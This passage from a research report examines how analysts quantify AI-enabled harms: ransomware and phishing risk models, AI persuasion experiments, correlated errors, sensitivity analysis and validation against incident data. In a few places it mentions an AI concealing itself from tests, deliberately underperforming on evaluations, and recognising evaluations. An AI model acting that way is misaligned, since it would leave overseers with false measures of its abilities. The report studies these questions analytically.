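The check is less independent than it looks, because the team built each scenario from the same traits that make up the score. A high correlation shows that tests of separate traits predict behaviour in longer simulations of those traits. We don't know whether the tests predict behaviour outside a simulation, and an AI that concealed itself well enough could do well on both the tests and the simulations. The score also leaves out how often real opportunities arise and how much damage would follow, so doubling it doesn't mean doubling the expected harm.

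### From a changed opinion to a measured harm

Manipulation is much easier to study than loss of control, because researchers can let people talk to an AI and measure the effect. In four experiments with 6,923 people, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the humans prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Its advantage came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

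In these experiments, the persuasive conversation always takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it has to arise naturally. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

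Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved support for a hypothetical ballot proposal by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Much of the difference was due to exposure, as 40% of the people in the secret-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

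A risk model would then have to estimate the effect on the election result. Suppose 30% of voters use a manipulative chatbot (an invented figure). A shift of 1 point among them changes the overall vote by 0.3 points. If the chatbot instead persuades openly and 5% of its users have the persuasive conversation, a shift of 21 points among those users also changes the overall vote by about 0.3 points. Either change would reverse the result only if the winning side would otherwise have had less than 50.3% of the vote.

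Even that calculation assumes that people vote as they answered and that nobody campaigns in response. It also assumes that a campaign pushing everyone the same way would have the same effect that Velez and colleagues measured when arguing against each person's existing view. In the open conversations, supporters of a basic income moved almost twice as far as opponents. The last step is the hardest, because analysts would need to say how much harm a different result causes, and voters disagree about whether a basic income would be harmful.

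Analysts can't skip these steps by counting how often an AI tries to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied conversations about public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. More frequent attempts at manipulation did not always come with larger effects on people, and the results varied by subject and country.

Fraud is a better candidate for a causal risk model, and SaferAI's phishing scenario already covers one kind of fraud. The donation experiment is relevant because it measured what people did with their money, though giving to a real charity differs from falling for a scam.

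### Harms without an attacker

Murray and colleagues list four kinds of risk for their method, and labour market disruption is not among them. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom are SaferAI staff, also exclude labour displacement and algorithmic bias, although they think some of their questions about method may apply to these areas too.

The likely reason is that SaferAI's four factors describe attacks. A company that replaces 50 clerks with software isn't attempting an attack that a defence might stop. The clerks' losses depend on whether other employers are hiring, which depends on what thousands of other companies do with AI. People also lose jobs every year without AI, and cheaper services may create new jobs, so analysts would need a model of the economy to estimate the difference AI makes.

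The severity bands in Wisakanto and colleagues' work can include such harms only if someone decides how they compare with others. In most of the severity table, one death is treated as equivalent to $10 million of damage or about 300 people out of work for at least a year. The level 5 entry for unemployment is evidently a misprint, since it requires only 15,000 people, while level 4 requires 12 million. Equating 300 unemployed people with one death is a value judgement that economic data can't settle.

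## How much do the results change when the assumptions change?

Ten steps that each succeed 76% of the time give an overall success rate of 6.4% (0.76¹⁰), the same as in SaferAI's ransomware baseline. If analysts overestimate each step by 5% in relative terms, at 79.8%, the overall rate comes out at 10.5%, which is 63% too high because 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. If they underestimate each step by 5%, the overall rate comes out 40% too low.

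When a model multiplies ten estimates, their errors partly cancel if some are too high and others too low. If the errors are unrelated and typically about 5%, the typical error in the product is about 16% (5% × √10). Errors of the same size produce a much larger error in the product if a bias pushes every estimate in the same direction.

A disagreement about one step can also change the estimated harm. In a test of its reviewer with falsified figures, SaferAI raised the chance that a gang manages to run its malicious code from 50% to 85%. The reviewer suggested about 60%, according to the log that Murray and colleagues published. Using 60% raises yearly harm in the baseline from $102 million to $123 million. The false 85% may have pulled the reviewer's answer upwards, so the answer isn't strong evidence against the original 50%.

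### Steps that succeed or fail together

If an attack has ten independent steps that each succeed 76% of the time, multiplying the rates correctly gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack works. But if one hidden cause, such as whether the firm has any security staff, decides the outcome of every step, all ten succeed or fail together and the attack works 76% of the time, about 12 times as often.

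Dependence between steps can also lower the overall success rate. Each of the ten steps fails in 24% of attempts, so if the failures overlapped little enough, every attempt would fail at some step and no attack would succeed. If we know only the ten average success rates, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0% to 76%.

SaferAI asks for each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, so the steps can depend on each other. But it assumes that the errors in an expert's estimates are independent. Each simulated draw picks one expert, then samples each risk factor separately from that expert's ranges. Among draws from the same expert, one with a high success rate for breaking in is no more likely than any other to have a high success rate for moving between machines.

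Picking one expert per draw keeps different experts' views separate, but it doesn't account for errors that affect all of one expert's answers. Someone who overestimates firms' defences will probably give estimates that are too low for several steps.

The invented break-in example from the start of this report shows how much correlation between factors can matter. Its three factors were the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost per break-in. The table keeps each factor's range the same and changes only how closely the factors move together, measured by the correlation between their logarithms.

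| Correlation between each pair | 90% interval for yearly harm | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million to $220 million | $34 million | $66 million |
| 0.5 | $2.8 million to $415 million | $34 million | $108 million |
| 1 | $1.7 million to $680 million | $34 million | $179 million |

The median doesn't change, so analysts who report only the median would not notice the difference.

### What copulas would add

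A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Here Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that factor *i* is no higher than xᵢ, F is the probability that every factor is no higher than its xᵢ, and C is the copula. Experts can give a range for each factor as before, and analysts add the links between factors afterwards. The table above uses the most common type, the Gaussian copula.

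Estimating the correlations between factors requires many extra judgements. SaferAI's ransomware study had ten factors, which make 45 pairs. If the correlations vary across the five levels of AI ability, there are 225 to estimate, on top of the 50 estimates each expert already made in each round. The correlations also have to be consistent with one another. For example, if factor A rises closely with factor B, and B with factor C, then A can't fall sharply as C rises.

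Analysts must also choose the type of copula, which matters most for extreme results. With a correlation of 0.5, a Gaussian copula implies that when one factor is in its top 5%, another is in its own top 5% about 24% of the time. For the top 0.1%, the figure is about 5%, so the link weakens as draws become more extreme. Some other copulas keep the extremes linked, but there are too few extreme cases to show which type is right.

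A simpler remedy is to add the shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, to the network as a variable with arrows to every factor it affects. Murray and colleagues describe both remedies but left them out of the cyber models for simplicity. In earlier work from the same organisation, Touzet and colleagues criticised published attempts to quantify AI risk for tending to overlook dependence.

Tests may understate what an AI can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the AI deliberately did badly. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other input once modellers include it. Suppose tests place an AI at the October 2025 level, but there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) that it can solve every benchmark task. Using the most likely values for small-firm ransomware, expected harm rises from $245 million to $338 million (0.7 × $245 million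 + 0.3 × $555 million). Adding more scenarios wouldn't average out this error, because the same mistaken test result would affect all of them.

### Most likely values and means

People asked for a central estimate tend to give the value they think most likely, according to research that Murray and colleagues cite. Analysts can't simply multiply these values to get an expected total, because the mean of a lopsided distribution differs from its most likely value.

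The ransomware baseline shows the size of the gap. In the next table, each published range sets the limits of a PERT distribution, and the factors are assumed to vary independently.

| Risk factor | Most likely value | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 13.5 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 229 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.92 million |
| Yearly harm | $102 million | $162 million |

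The chance of success falls because several of its ranges extend further down than up. The other three factors more than make up for this, so expected harm is about 60% above the headline figure.

For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, whose height at probability *p* is proportional to:

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The mean of a beta curve is α ÷ (α + β). If α and β are both above 1, its peak is at (α − 1) ÷ (α + β − 2). The curve has only these two adjustable numbers, but an expert supplies three values (low, most likely and high), so usually no beta curve can match all three.

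The baseline estimate for running malicious code has a most likely value of 50% and a range of 20% to 90%. A beta curve that peaks at 50% must be symmetrical, so it can't have that range. The curve with α = 3 and β = 2 comes fairly close, with a range of 25% to 90%, but it peaks at 67% and has a mean of 60%. Using that mean instead of 50% raises the total by a fifth.

The lognormal distribution, the bell curve on a logarithmic scale from earlier examples, is a common alternative to SaferAI's PERT curves for quantities. It has no upper limit. Righetti uses it for several factors in the epidemic model. Murray and colleagues mention it as an option for costs but use one family of curves for simplicity.

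The choice of distribution affects both the mean and the extremes. A PERT curve from zero to $1.5 million that peaks at $375,000 has a 90% interval of about $115,000 to $990,000 and a mean of $500,000. A lognormal curve with the same 90% interval has a lower mean, about $420,000, but a 1-in-1,000 chance of a value above $2.5 million, while the PERT curve has no chance of a value above $1.5 million.

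Narrower ranges can lower expected harm, as in SaferAI's espionage scenario. This can happen even if the best guess rises. For example, if an estimator raises the most likely number of gangs from 10 to 12 but narrows the range from 1–40 to 9–16, the mean drops from 13.5 to 12.2.

### Rare, extreme losses

Some losses are so unevenly distributed that a few disasters make up much of the total. Analysts often describe these with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss above *x* is:

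P(loss > x) = (smallest loss ÷ x)^α

The lower the exponent α, the more common the disasters. The table compares three invented cases in which the smallest loss is $100,000.

| α | Median loss | Losses above $10 million | Mean loss | Share of total damage from losses above $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $159,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $300,000 | 10% |
| 1.2 | $178,000 | 1 in 250 | $600,000 | 40% |
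| 1.1 | $188,000 | 1 in 160 | $1.1 million | 63% |

An expert who has seen 50 ordinary cases could hardly tell these three distributions apart, because their medians differ by less than a fifth and the expert would probably never have seen a loss above $10 million under any of them. Yet the highest mean is almost four times the lowest, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less.

It is better to ask experts about rare, extreme losses separately, because an expert thinking about a typical attack could easily leave them out. Suppose one successful ransomware attack in 1,000 spreads out of control and causes an extra $1 billion of damage (invented figures). At 128 successful attacks a year, this would happen only about once every eight years, but it would add $1 million to the average damage per attack and raise average yearly harm from $102 million to $230 million.

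Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when losses are distributed like this, and they recommend modelling the extremes separately. In the cyber report, they add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

Righetti had the same difficulty with natural epidemics. Most of the historical distributions he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution, his 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths implies only a 1-in-2,000 chance that an epidemic kills more than 100 million people, and such epidemics contribute about 3% of the expected deaths.

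His estimate therefore depends on largely setting aside the events that most affect the historical averages. The forecasters in his survey give some support for this, because they thought deliberate epidemics of that size were far less likely than the historical record implies.

A simulation can also separate uncertainty about an average from chance variation between years. An outer loop draws a value for each uncertain average, and an inner loop simulates individual years. Murray and colleagues left out the inner loop. Omitting it matters little for ransomware, because if the right average is 128 successful attacks a year and the attacks succeed independently, the yearly number would typically be within about 11 of that average. Omitting it would matter much more for epidemics, because almost every year has none.

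### Which factors matter most?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the result. Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta index, which compares the distribution of total harm before and after one factor becomes known:

δᵢ = ½ × average over xᵢ of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | xᵢ)| dy

Here f(y) is the distribution of total harm, and f(y | xᵢ) is its distribution once we know that factor *i* equals xᵢ. The index is 0 if knowing the factor's value doesn't change the distribution, and it approaches 1 if knowing the value almost determines the total. The index also reflects changes in the shape of the distribution, which a comparison of averages does not.

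Murray and colleagues found that no single factor was enough to explain the uncertainty in total harm, and concluded that all four contribute to a similar degree. The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from that finding, because one factor can contribute much more than the others without explaining all of the uncertainty. In the invented break-in example, the cost per break-in accounts for 73% of the uncertainty (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale), but if we learned that the cost was exactly $200,000, the 90% interval for yearly harm would still run from $13 million to $91 million.

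In a rough calculation for the ransomware baseline, some factors affect the result more than others. In the next table, each factor varies across its published range while the others stay at their most likely values. The last column is calculated by treating the ranges as 90% intervals of independent lognormal distributions.

| Risk factor | Harm at low end | Harm at high end | Share of uncertainty |
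|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | $10 million | $409 million | 52% |
| Attempts per gang | $38 million | $256 million | 14% |
| Damage per success | $45 million | $243 million | 11% |
| Running malicious code | $41 million | $184 million | 9% |
| Getting into the network | $43 million | $153 million | 6% |
| Gaining higher permissions | $37 million | $131 million | 6% |
| All other stages | – | – | 2% |

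The number of gangs contributes about half of the uncertainty, and all the stages of the attack together contribute about a quarter. These figures are for one scenario without AI, whereas SaferAI's indices cover nine scenarios at several levels of AI ability, so both results can be correct, but they suggest different priorities. In the scenario without AI, counting gangs would reduce the uncertainty more than any amount of work on the individual stages.

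Righetti attributes the epidemic model's wide baseline intervals mainly to uncertainty about how many biology PhDs would try to cause an epidemic and how many people an epidemic would kill. He puts the first at 0.03 to 3 per million each year. Each range spans a factor of 100.

Righetti tried higher values for ability and willingness, and he calls these trials a basis for future sensitivity analyses. He changed only the inputs for science graduates, so the trials don't test the willingness of PhDs, even though he names it as a main source of uncertainty in the baseline.

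Uncertainty accumulated along the chain in the answers from his 11 reviewers. Their median range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, about 100 for the annual probability of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths.

### What is it worth to learn one factor better?

The most uncertain factor isn't always the one most worth studying. Murray and colleagues propose choosing research by its value of information, which is the expected benefit of deciding after learning something instead of deciding now:

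value of information = lowest expected cost when deciding now − expected cost when deciding after learning the result

Suppose each ransomware gang causes $10 million of harm a year, and there are either 5 gangs or 25, with equal probability. A government can pay $40 million a year for a measure that halves the harm. These numbers are invented.

| | Harm without the measure | Measure plus remaining harm | Cheaper choice |
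|---|---|---|---|
| 5 gangs | $50 million | $65 million | No measure |
| 25 gangs | $250 million | $165 million | Measure |
| Average | $150 million | $115 million | Measure |

If the government must decide now, it should pay for the measure, at an expected cost of $115 million. If it could first learn the true number of gangs, it would pay only when there were 25. Its expected cost would then be $107.5 million, the average of $50 million and $165 million. Knowing the number of gangs is therefore worth $7.5 million a year, so a study that costs more than this isn't worth doing for this decision.

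Real studies are sometimes wrong. A study that gives the right answer 90% of the time is worth only $2.5 million, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because the government would adopt the measure whatever the study found. Even if the less accurate study pointed to 5 gangs, there would still be a 20% chance of 25, and the measure would remain the cheaper choice ($85 million against $90 million).

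The value also depends on the available options and their costs. If the measure cost $5 million, the government should buy it in either case, so the number of gangs wouldn't affect the decision. A sensitivity index can't show this because it describes only how uncertain the harm is.

### Errors in the structure

Touzet and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Estimation error comes from having limited data about an input, and more data usually reduces it. Approximation error comes from simplifications in the model, and collecting more data about the inputs does not remove it.

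A model might treat every phishing attempt as an independent event with the same chance of success, but real attackers learn from failure. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 18%. If the attackers learn enough during the first 100 attempts to double their chance on each of the next 100, it rises to 26%. Measuring the success rate exactly in the first 100 attempts would not correct this error, because the model would still assume that the rate stays the same.

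The published intervals mostly cover uncertainty about inputs. Every simulated draw in SaferAI's ransomware model uses the same structure, so running more draws can't show how the results would change if the model included a second way into the network, partly successful attacks, or feedback between attackers and defenders.

Analysts can represent some of the doubt about a model's structure by building several models with different structures and giving each a weight. The weights are judgements, and the set of models will not include structures that nobody has thought of. Righetti took a simpler approach and let the reviewers depart from his model in their final estimates. Several did, but overall their estimates stayed fairly close to what the model implied. They had just seen the model's result, so their estimates are weak evidence that its structure is right.

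## Are the estimates accurate?

SaferAI has checked its ransomware baseline against known ransom payments, but it has not compared its estimates of AI uplift with records of real attacks. Confidence in the uplift estimates therefore depends on the method used to produce them. In 2026 Fabien Roger, an empirical AI safety researcher, asked in the comments on SaferAI's LessWrong post whether multiplying many narrow estimates gives a better answer than asking experts for the total. Jakub Krys replied for SaferAI.

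### One direct question or many narrow ones?

Roger's alternative was to show cybersecurity experts a new AI model, tell them everything it can do, and ask how much damage they expect in a year. He guessed that this would be more accurate, especially when the experts know more about the AI than its benchmark scores. He still wanted them to explain their reasoning, with rough calculations if they liked, so that others could check it.

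His main objection was that a fixed chain of steps leaves out factors that could each change the estimate enormously. Attacks may multiply once they prove profitable, defenders may respond once losses mount, and governments might intervene. AI might make new kinds of attack possible, or help companies find flaws in their own software before attackers do. An expert can allow for all of this when estimating total damage, but not when estimating only the chance of getting into a network.

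Experts had told SaferAI that narrower questions were easier to reason about, but Krys wasn't sure whether asking them also improved the total that SaferAI calculates from the answers. He also argued that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from, which is one of the main things SaferAI wants to know. Murray and colleagues likewise hope that detailed numbers will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

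Krys said another advantage is that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger called this a bad reason. Suppose two experts accept every figure in the ransomware baseline of $102 million a year. One expects the profits to attract new gangs until the harm doubles, while the other expects police and victims to respond and halve it. If SaferAI asked them directly for the annual harm, they would answer $204 million and $51 million. The chain gives $102 million for both, so the results don't show their fourfold disagreement.

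Krys replied that experts may also give different totals because they have different scenarios in mind. In an invented example, one expert might answer $50 million while thinking of firms with up to 100 employees, and another $200 million while thinking of firms with up to 500, even if they would agree about any particular firm. Narrow questions reduce such misunderstandings. He then accepted that different interpretations might be useful, because the experts' average would cover more possibilities. He had no good counterargument, and SaferAI had not tested the idea.

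In the last round, Roger doubted that narrow questions plus a risk model would do much better than the informal best judgement of one group of specialists, such as the evaluation organisation METR, though he said he didn't know the field well. In a later comment on a different subject, he suggested that AI risk reports should contain less analysis of the kind nuclear engineers do, and should instead explain how much real-world feedback companies will get before it is too late to correct their assumptions.

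Krys agreed that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static, but he doubted that experts would handle feedback any better in their heads. SaferAI would like to use both methods and correct the detailed models with the direct answers, but it hasn't had the time, or the money to pay enough experts.

### Experiments on splitting a forecast

Krys cited *Uncertain Judgments*, a textbook on expert elicitation that refers to studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 as evidence that detailed questions produce better judgements. He warned that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) mention a 2006 review by Armstrong that identified when splitting a forecast had improved accuracy, so the benefit depends on the problem.

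Suppose experts' direct guesses at yearly harm are typically wrong by a factor of 10. If they instead estimate four quantities and multiply them, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 2 in unrelated directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 4, which is better than the direct guess. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 4, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 16, which is worse. Errors of a factor of 2 also produce a 16-fold error if they all point the same way. Splitting the estimate works when experts know the parts much better than the whole, and it is doubtful that they do for a part such as the number of ransomware gangs.

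In April 2019, Gomez and colleagues tested forecasts of other people's decisions by asking 96 people whether three things would happen in the next 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, the head of Coca-Cola announcing a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal playing in a hard-court competition. Participants first estimated each probability directly. They then estimated the minimum chance of success the person would need in order to act, and the actual chance of success.

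The team combined the last two answers in four ways. For example, a participant might think May would call an election only if her chance of success were at least 50%, and put her actual chance at 60%.

| Rule for combining the answers | Chance that she acts |
|---|---|
| She always takes the better option | 100% |
| Her choice is random, in proportion to the value of each option | 55% |
| Her choice is random, in proportion to an exponential of each value | 52% |
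| She takes the better option, but the forecaster is unsure of both answers | 69% |

The last figure also depends on how unsure the forecaster is, which Gomez and colleagues represent with a parameter (0.2 here, an invented value). Depending on that parameter, the same two answers can produce anything from near-even odds to certainty.

Three of the four rules produced more accurate forecasts than the direct answers, and the fourth produced less accurate ones. This is modest support for SaferAI's approach, because the experiment covered only three events. If none of the events happened, a rule that lowered everyone's forecasts would look good. Predicting one famous person's decision also differs from estimating the steps of a cyberattack.

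About 30% of the direct answers also conflicted with the same person's narrower answers, and almost two-thirds of the participants contradicted themselves at least once. Most of the conflicts remained when participants answered the direct question again. This is a problem for Roger's proposal, because it shows that people who estimate a total don't necessarily use what they believe about its parts.

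Asking an LLM for several estimates instead of one may not help much either. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that this doesn't consistently make the model's answers less biased.

### Both methods on the same risk

John Halstead and Luca Righetti's GovAI report on computer worms comes closest to the comparison Krys had in mind. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate how able and willing various attackers were to release a worm that destroys data, then put the answers into a risk model. They also asked participants to estimate the overall risk directly. Each round of the survey had 17 to 21 people.

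In the AI scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use AI to write an "elite exploit" in three months. An elite exploit is attack code that spreads without user action, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. The table shows the median direct answers for 2026.

| Question | Group | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | 12% | 41% |
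| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | Superforecasters | 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The answers about a single worm fit the risk model fairly well. Halstead and Righetti calculate that the experts' baseline probabilities imply $2.4 billion of yearly damage from the first major worm, and the superforecasters' imply about $1 billion. In the risk model, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. The historical baseline is similar, since WannaCry and NotPetya together caused about $11 billion of damage, or on the order of $1 billion a year when averaged over the period since 2009.

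The direct answers about total damage are roughly ten times the historical average. Halstead and Righetti consider these baselines implausible because they expect the few largest worms to cause most of the damage and smaller ones to add little.

The format of the question may explain part of the gap. Participants gave a probability for each range of damage, and the median expert put 0.095% on damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If the average loss in that range were $3 trillion, this answer alone would add almost $3 billion to the expected annual damage. Few people can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, but here that difference changes the estimate by more than the historical average. Roger proposed asking for the median damage, which would avoid this problem but ignore rare disasters.

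The comparison has other weaknesses. The same people answered both kinds of question, and the risk model covers only the first major worm of the year. The historical average comes from only two events, so the long-run frequency is uncertain, with a standard 95% interval from one such worm every 66 years to about one every two years.

### Have attacks risen as predicted?

SaferAI's most likely values imply that the best AI of October 2025 would roughly double successful ransomware attacks on small firms, from 128 to about 270 a year. The share of victims who pay hardly changes in these estimates, so total ransoms should roughly double as well. In 2025, ransomware attacks of all kinds rose by about half, while Chainalysis found that total payments fell by 8%. SaferAI was right about the direction of change for attacks but not for ransoms.

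This is a weak test because SaferAI compared a world where every gang has unrestricted AI with a world where none does. Assuming no gang had AI in 2024 and nothing else changed, the model would match a 50% rise in attacks if 46% of gangs gained access in 2025. A different share would imply a different rise, and nobody has measured the share.

Counts of ransomware attacks often rely on the victims that gangs name in public, and gangs mostly name those who haven't paid. According to Chainalysis, the share of victims who refused to pay rose from 37% in 2024 to 71% in 2025. If gangs named every victim who refused and nobody else, this change would almost double the count with no increase in attacks.

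Losses from cyber-enabled crime recorded by the FBI also grew, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). This matches the direction of SaferAI's phishing estimate, which rose more than any of its other estimates, but the FBI's total includes many crimes besides phishing.

The institute also asked AI experts for direct forecasts of the FBI's figures. The table shows the medians.

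| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

The experts expected losses to more than double by 2031 even if AI progressed slowly, so a rise in losses would be poor evidence of rapid progress. Anyone can compare these forecasts with the FBI's published totals. SaferAI's ransomware scenario is harder to check, because official figures don't separately count attacks on small firms in which the attackers got in through a software flaw and both stole and encrypted data.

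In autumn 2026, officials in several countries reported more attacks involving AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It seems that the number of attempts increased more than the skill behind each one. In the estimates from SaferAI's LLM estimators, attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to uplift, so the British description may be evidence against those estimates, unless most of the extra attacks came from new attackers.

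The increase in Japan was larger. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. The daily rate in October was about eight times the spring rate. In SaferAI's small-firm scenario, an AI that solves every benchmark task multiplies successful attacks by only about 4.6. But 16 days is a short period, the Japanese figures cover every kind of victim, and a single flaw in a popular product can lead to hundreds of reports.

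In December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is consistent with the higher harm in SaferAI's sabotage scenarios, but it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or what they cost.

SaferAI's ransomware estimate has such a wide range that even an exact figure for total harm would be unlikely to contradict it. The 90% interval for the October 2025 AI runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, so it would contain the true value whether AI had halved the baseline harm or multiplied it by ten. Data on individual factors, such as the number of gangs, would test the estimate more strictly.

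### What would isolate the effect of AI?

The number of break-ins AI caused depends on how many would have happened without it, so neither the yearly increase in break-ins nor the count of those involving AI measures its effect. In an invented example, a country records 1,000 break-ins one year and 1,500 the next, and attackers used AI in 600 of the 1,500. If all 600 would have happened anyway, AI caused none, and something else explains the increase. If none of the 600 would have happened without AI, it caused all of them, and break-ins would otherwise have fallen to 900.

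People easily confuse the total cost of attacks that involve AI with the cost that AI adds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant wrote that attacks that "include AI" already cost far more than $20 billion a year worldwide. AI would have added that whole amount only if none of the attacks would have happened without it.

The records also have gaps. Jackson and colleagues point out in their September 2026 paper on the expert workshop that databases of software flaws typically don't note whether AI was involved. Incident reports often omit which tools the attackers used, and sources differ widely on the damage. Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't will also become harder as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

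Better data would record failed attempts as well as successes, and show what the AI did in each attack. Analysts would also need a comparison group. Suppose gangs that gain access to a new AI go from 10 successful attacks a month to 16, while similar gangs without access go from 10 to 13 (invented figures). The first group's attacks would probably have risen by three anyway, so the AI accounts for three of the six extra attacks. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the AI, which is unlikely if the most ambitious gangs adopt AI first.

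A sudden change in access could help with this problem, because attackers don't choose when it happens. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its Fable model for all users. Researchers could compare attacks before and during the suspension, but many attackers could have switched to another company's AI, and Fable already had strong safeguards against hacking.

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that randomly give only some participants access to AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that such experiments may eventually be the only way to measure uplift. But they can't show how many criminals will adopt the AI or how many attacks those criminals will attempt.

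### What do years without an attack show?

For rare catastrophes, the record may be empty for decades whichever estimate is right. Righetti put the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic at 0.15% without further help from AI and about 1.0% with it. If the annual chance is *p* and stays the same, then:

P(no epidemic in *n* years) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The probability of ten years without an epidemic is 98.5% under the lower estimate and 90.4% under the higher one. An epidemic is unlikely under both, so a decade without one barely helps show which estimate is more accurate. The table shows how far the evidence would move someone who initially considers the two equally likely.

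| Evidence | Probability that the higher estimate is right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10 years without an epidemic | 48% |
| 50 years without an epidemic | 39% |
| 100 years without an epidemic | 30% |
| An epidemic in the first year | 87% |

If we had no prior estimate, ten years without an epidemic would rule out only annual risks above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% annual risk would take about 300 years, and AI and the defences against it will change in that time. A single epidemic would be far more informative, but the models are meant to help prevent epidemics.

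Analysts can learn faster from attempts. If Righetti's rates apply to everyone in each of his three groups, about 13 people worldwide would make a serious attempt in five years at baseline, and about 26 in the AI-assisted scenario. With complete records, analysts could usually tell the two scenarios apart within those five years. But police records are far from complete, and counting attempts would test only one of the model's six factors.

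Smaller incidents can also help, unless they are too small to resemble the catastrophe. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion of damage and far more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid so far. The main obstacle for attackers appears to be running such a large operation, and causing a brief local blackout would hardly test their ability to do that.

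### What the expert workshop left open

According to Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper, participants considered validation one of the field's least developed areas. Nobody can show that a model of catastrophic risk is valid without outcomes to compare it with, and waiting for those outcomes would defeat the model's purpose. The participants didn't agree on what standard of evidence would be good enough without them.

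One suggestion is to check a model's internal behaviour. If the total barely changes when one input varies a lot, an error in that input matters less. If the factors keep the same ranking when different experts supply the numbers, the model's structure is at least coherent. But a model could pass both checks and still leave out an important route to harm.

Another suggestion was to test one part of a model at a time. Researchers could run a trial with novice hackers, with and without AI, and compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. They would have to make this comparison before adding the result to the model, because a model can't be tested on data used to build it. Trials like this can reveal errors in forecasts. In the Active Site trial, far fewer novices with AI completed the laboratory tasks than forecasters had expected.

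The dispute between Roger and Krys also came up at the workshop, where some participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which may look more accurate than they are. Jackson and colleagues list how much detail to include as a research question. They also recommend building several models with different structures. If two models give different estimates of yearly damage but rank the same defence as most helpful, policymakers might still be able to use that result. The match is less reassuring if the models share a mistaken assumption, such as that defences never change.

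In one earlier case, a risk study's ranking of causes held up better than its numbers. The American nuclear regulator's 1975 study of reactor accidents drew heavy criticism, and the regulator withdrew its support for some of the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with faults of that kind. The accident gave engineers a reason to take the study's structure seriously while they revised its probabilities, although one accident can't confirm a ranking.

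LLM estimators often give estimates similar to those of human experts, but nobody has shown that either group's estimates are accurate for real attacks. Jackson and colleagues also see a risk of circularity, because the estimators are the same kind of system as the AI being assessed. As language models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their estimates of AI risk could become biased in ways that are hard to detect.

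The participants did not settle how often modellers should update their work, but most preferred updating it when the evidence changes rather than on fixed dates. The evidence might change, for example, after the release of a much more capable AI or the discovery of a new kind of attack. Modellers would need a record of the assumptions and evidence behind each estimate to know which estimates a new event affects.

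## Do the models improve decisions?

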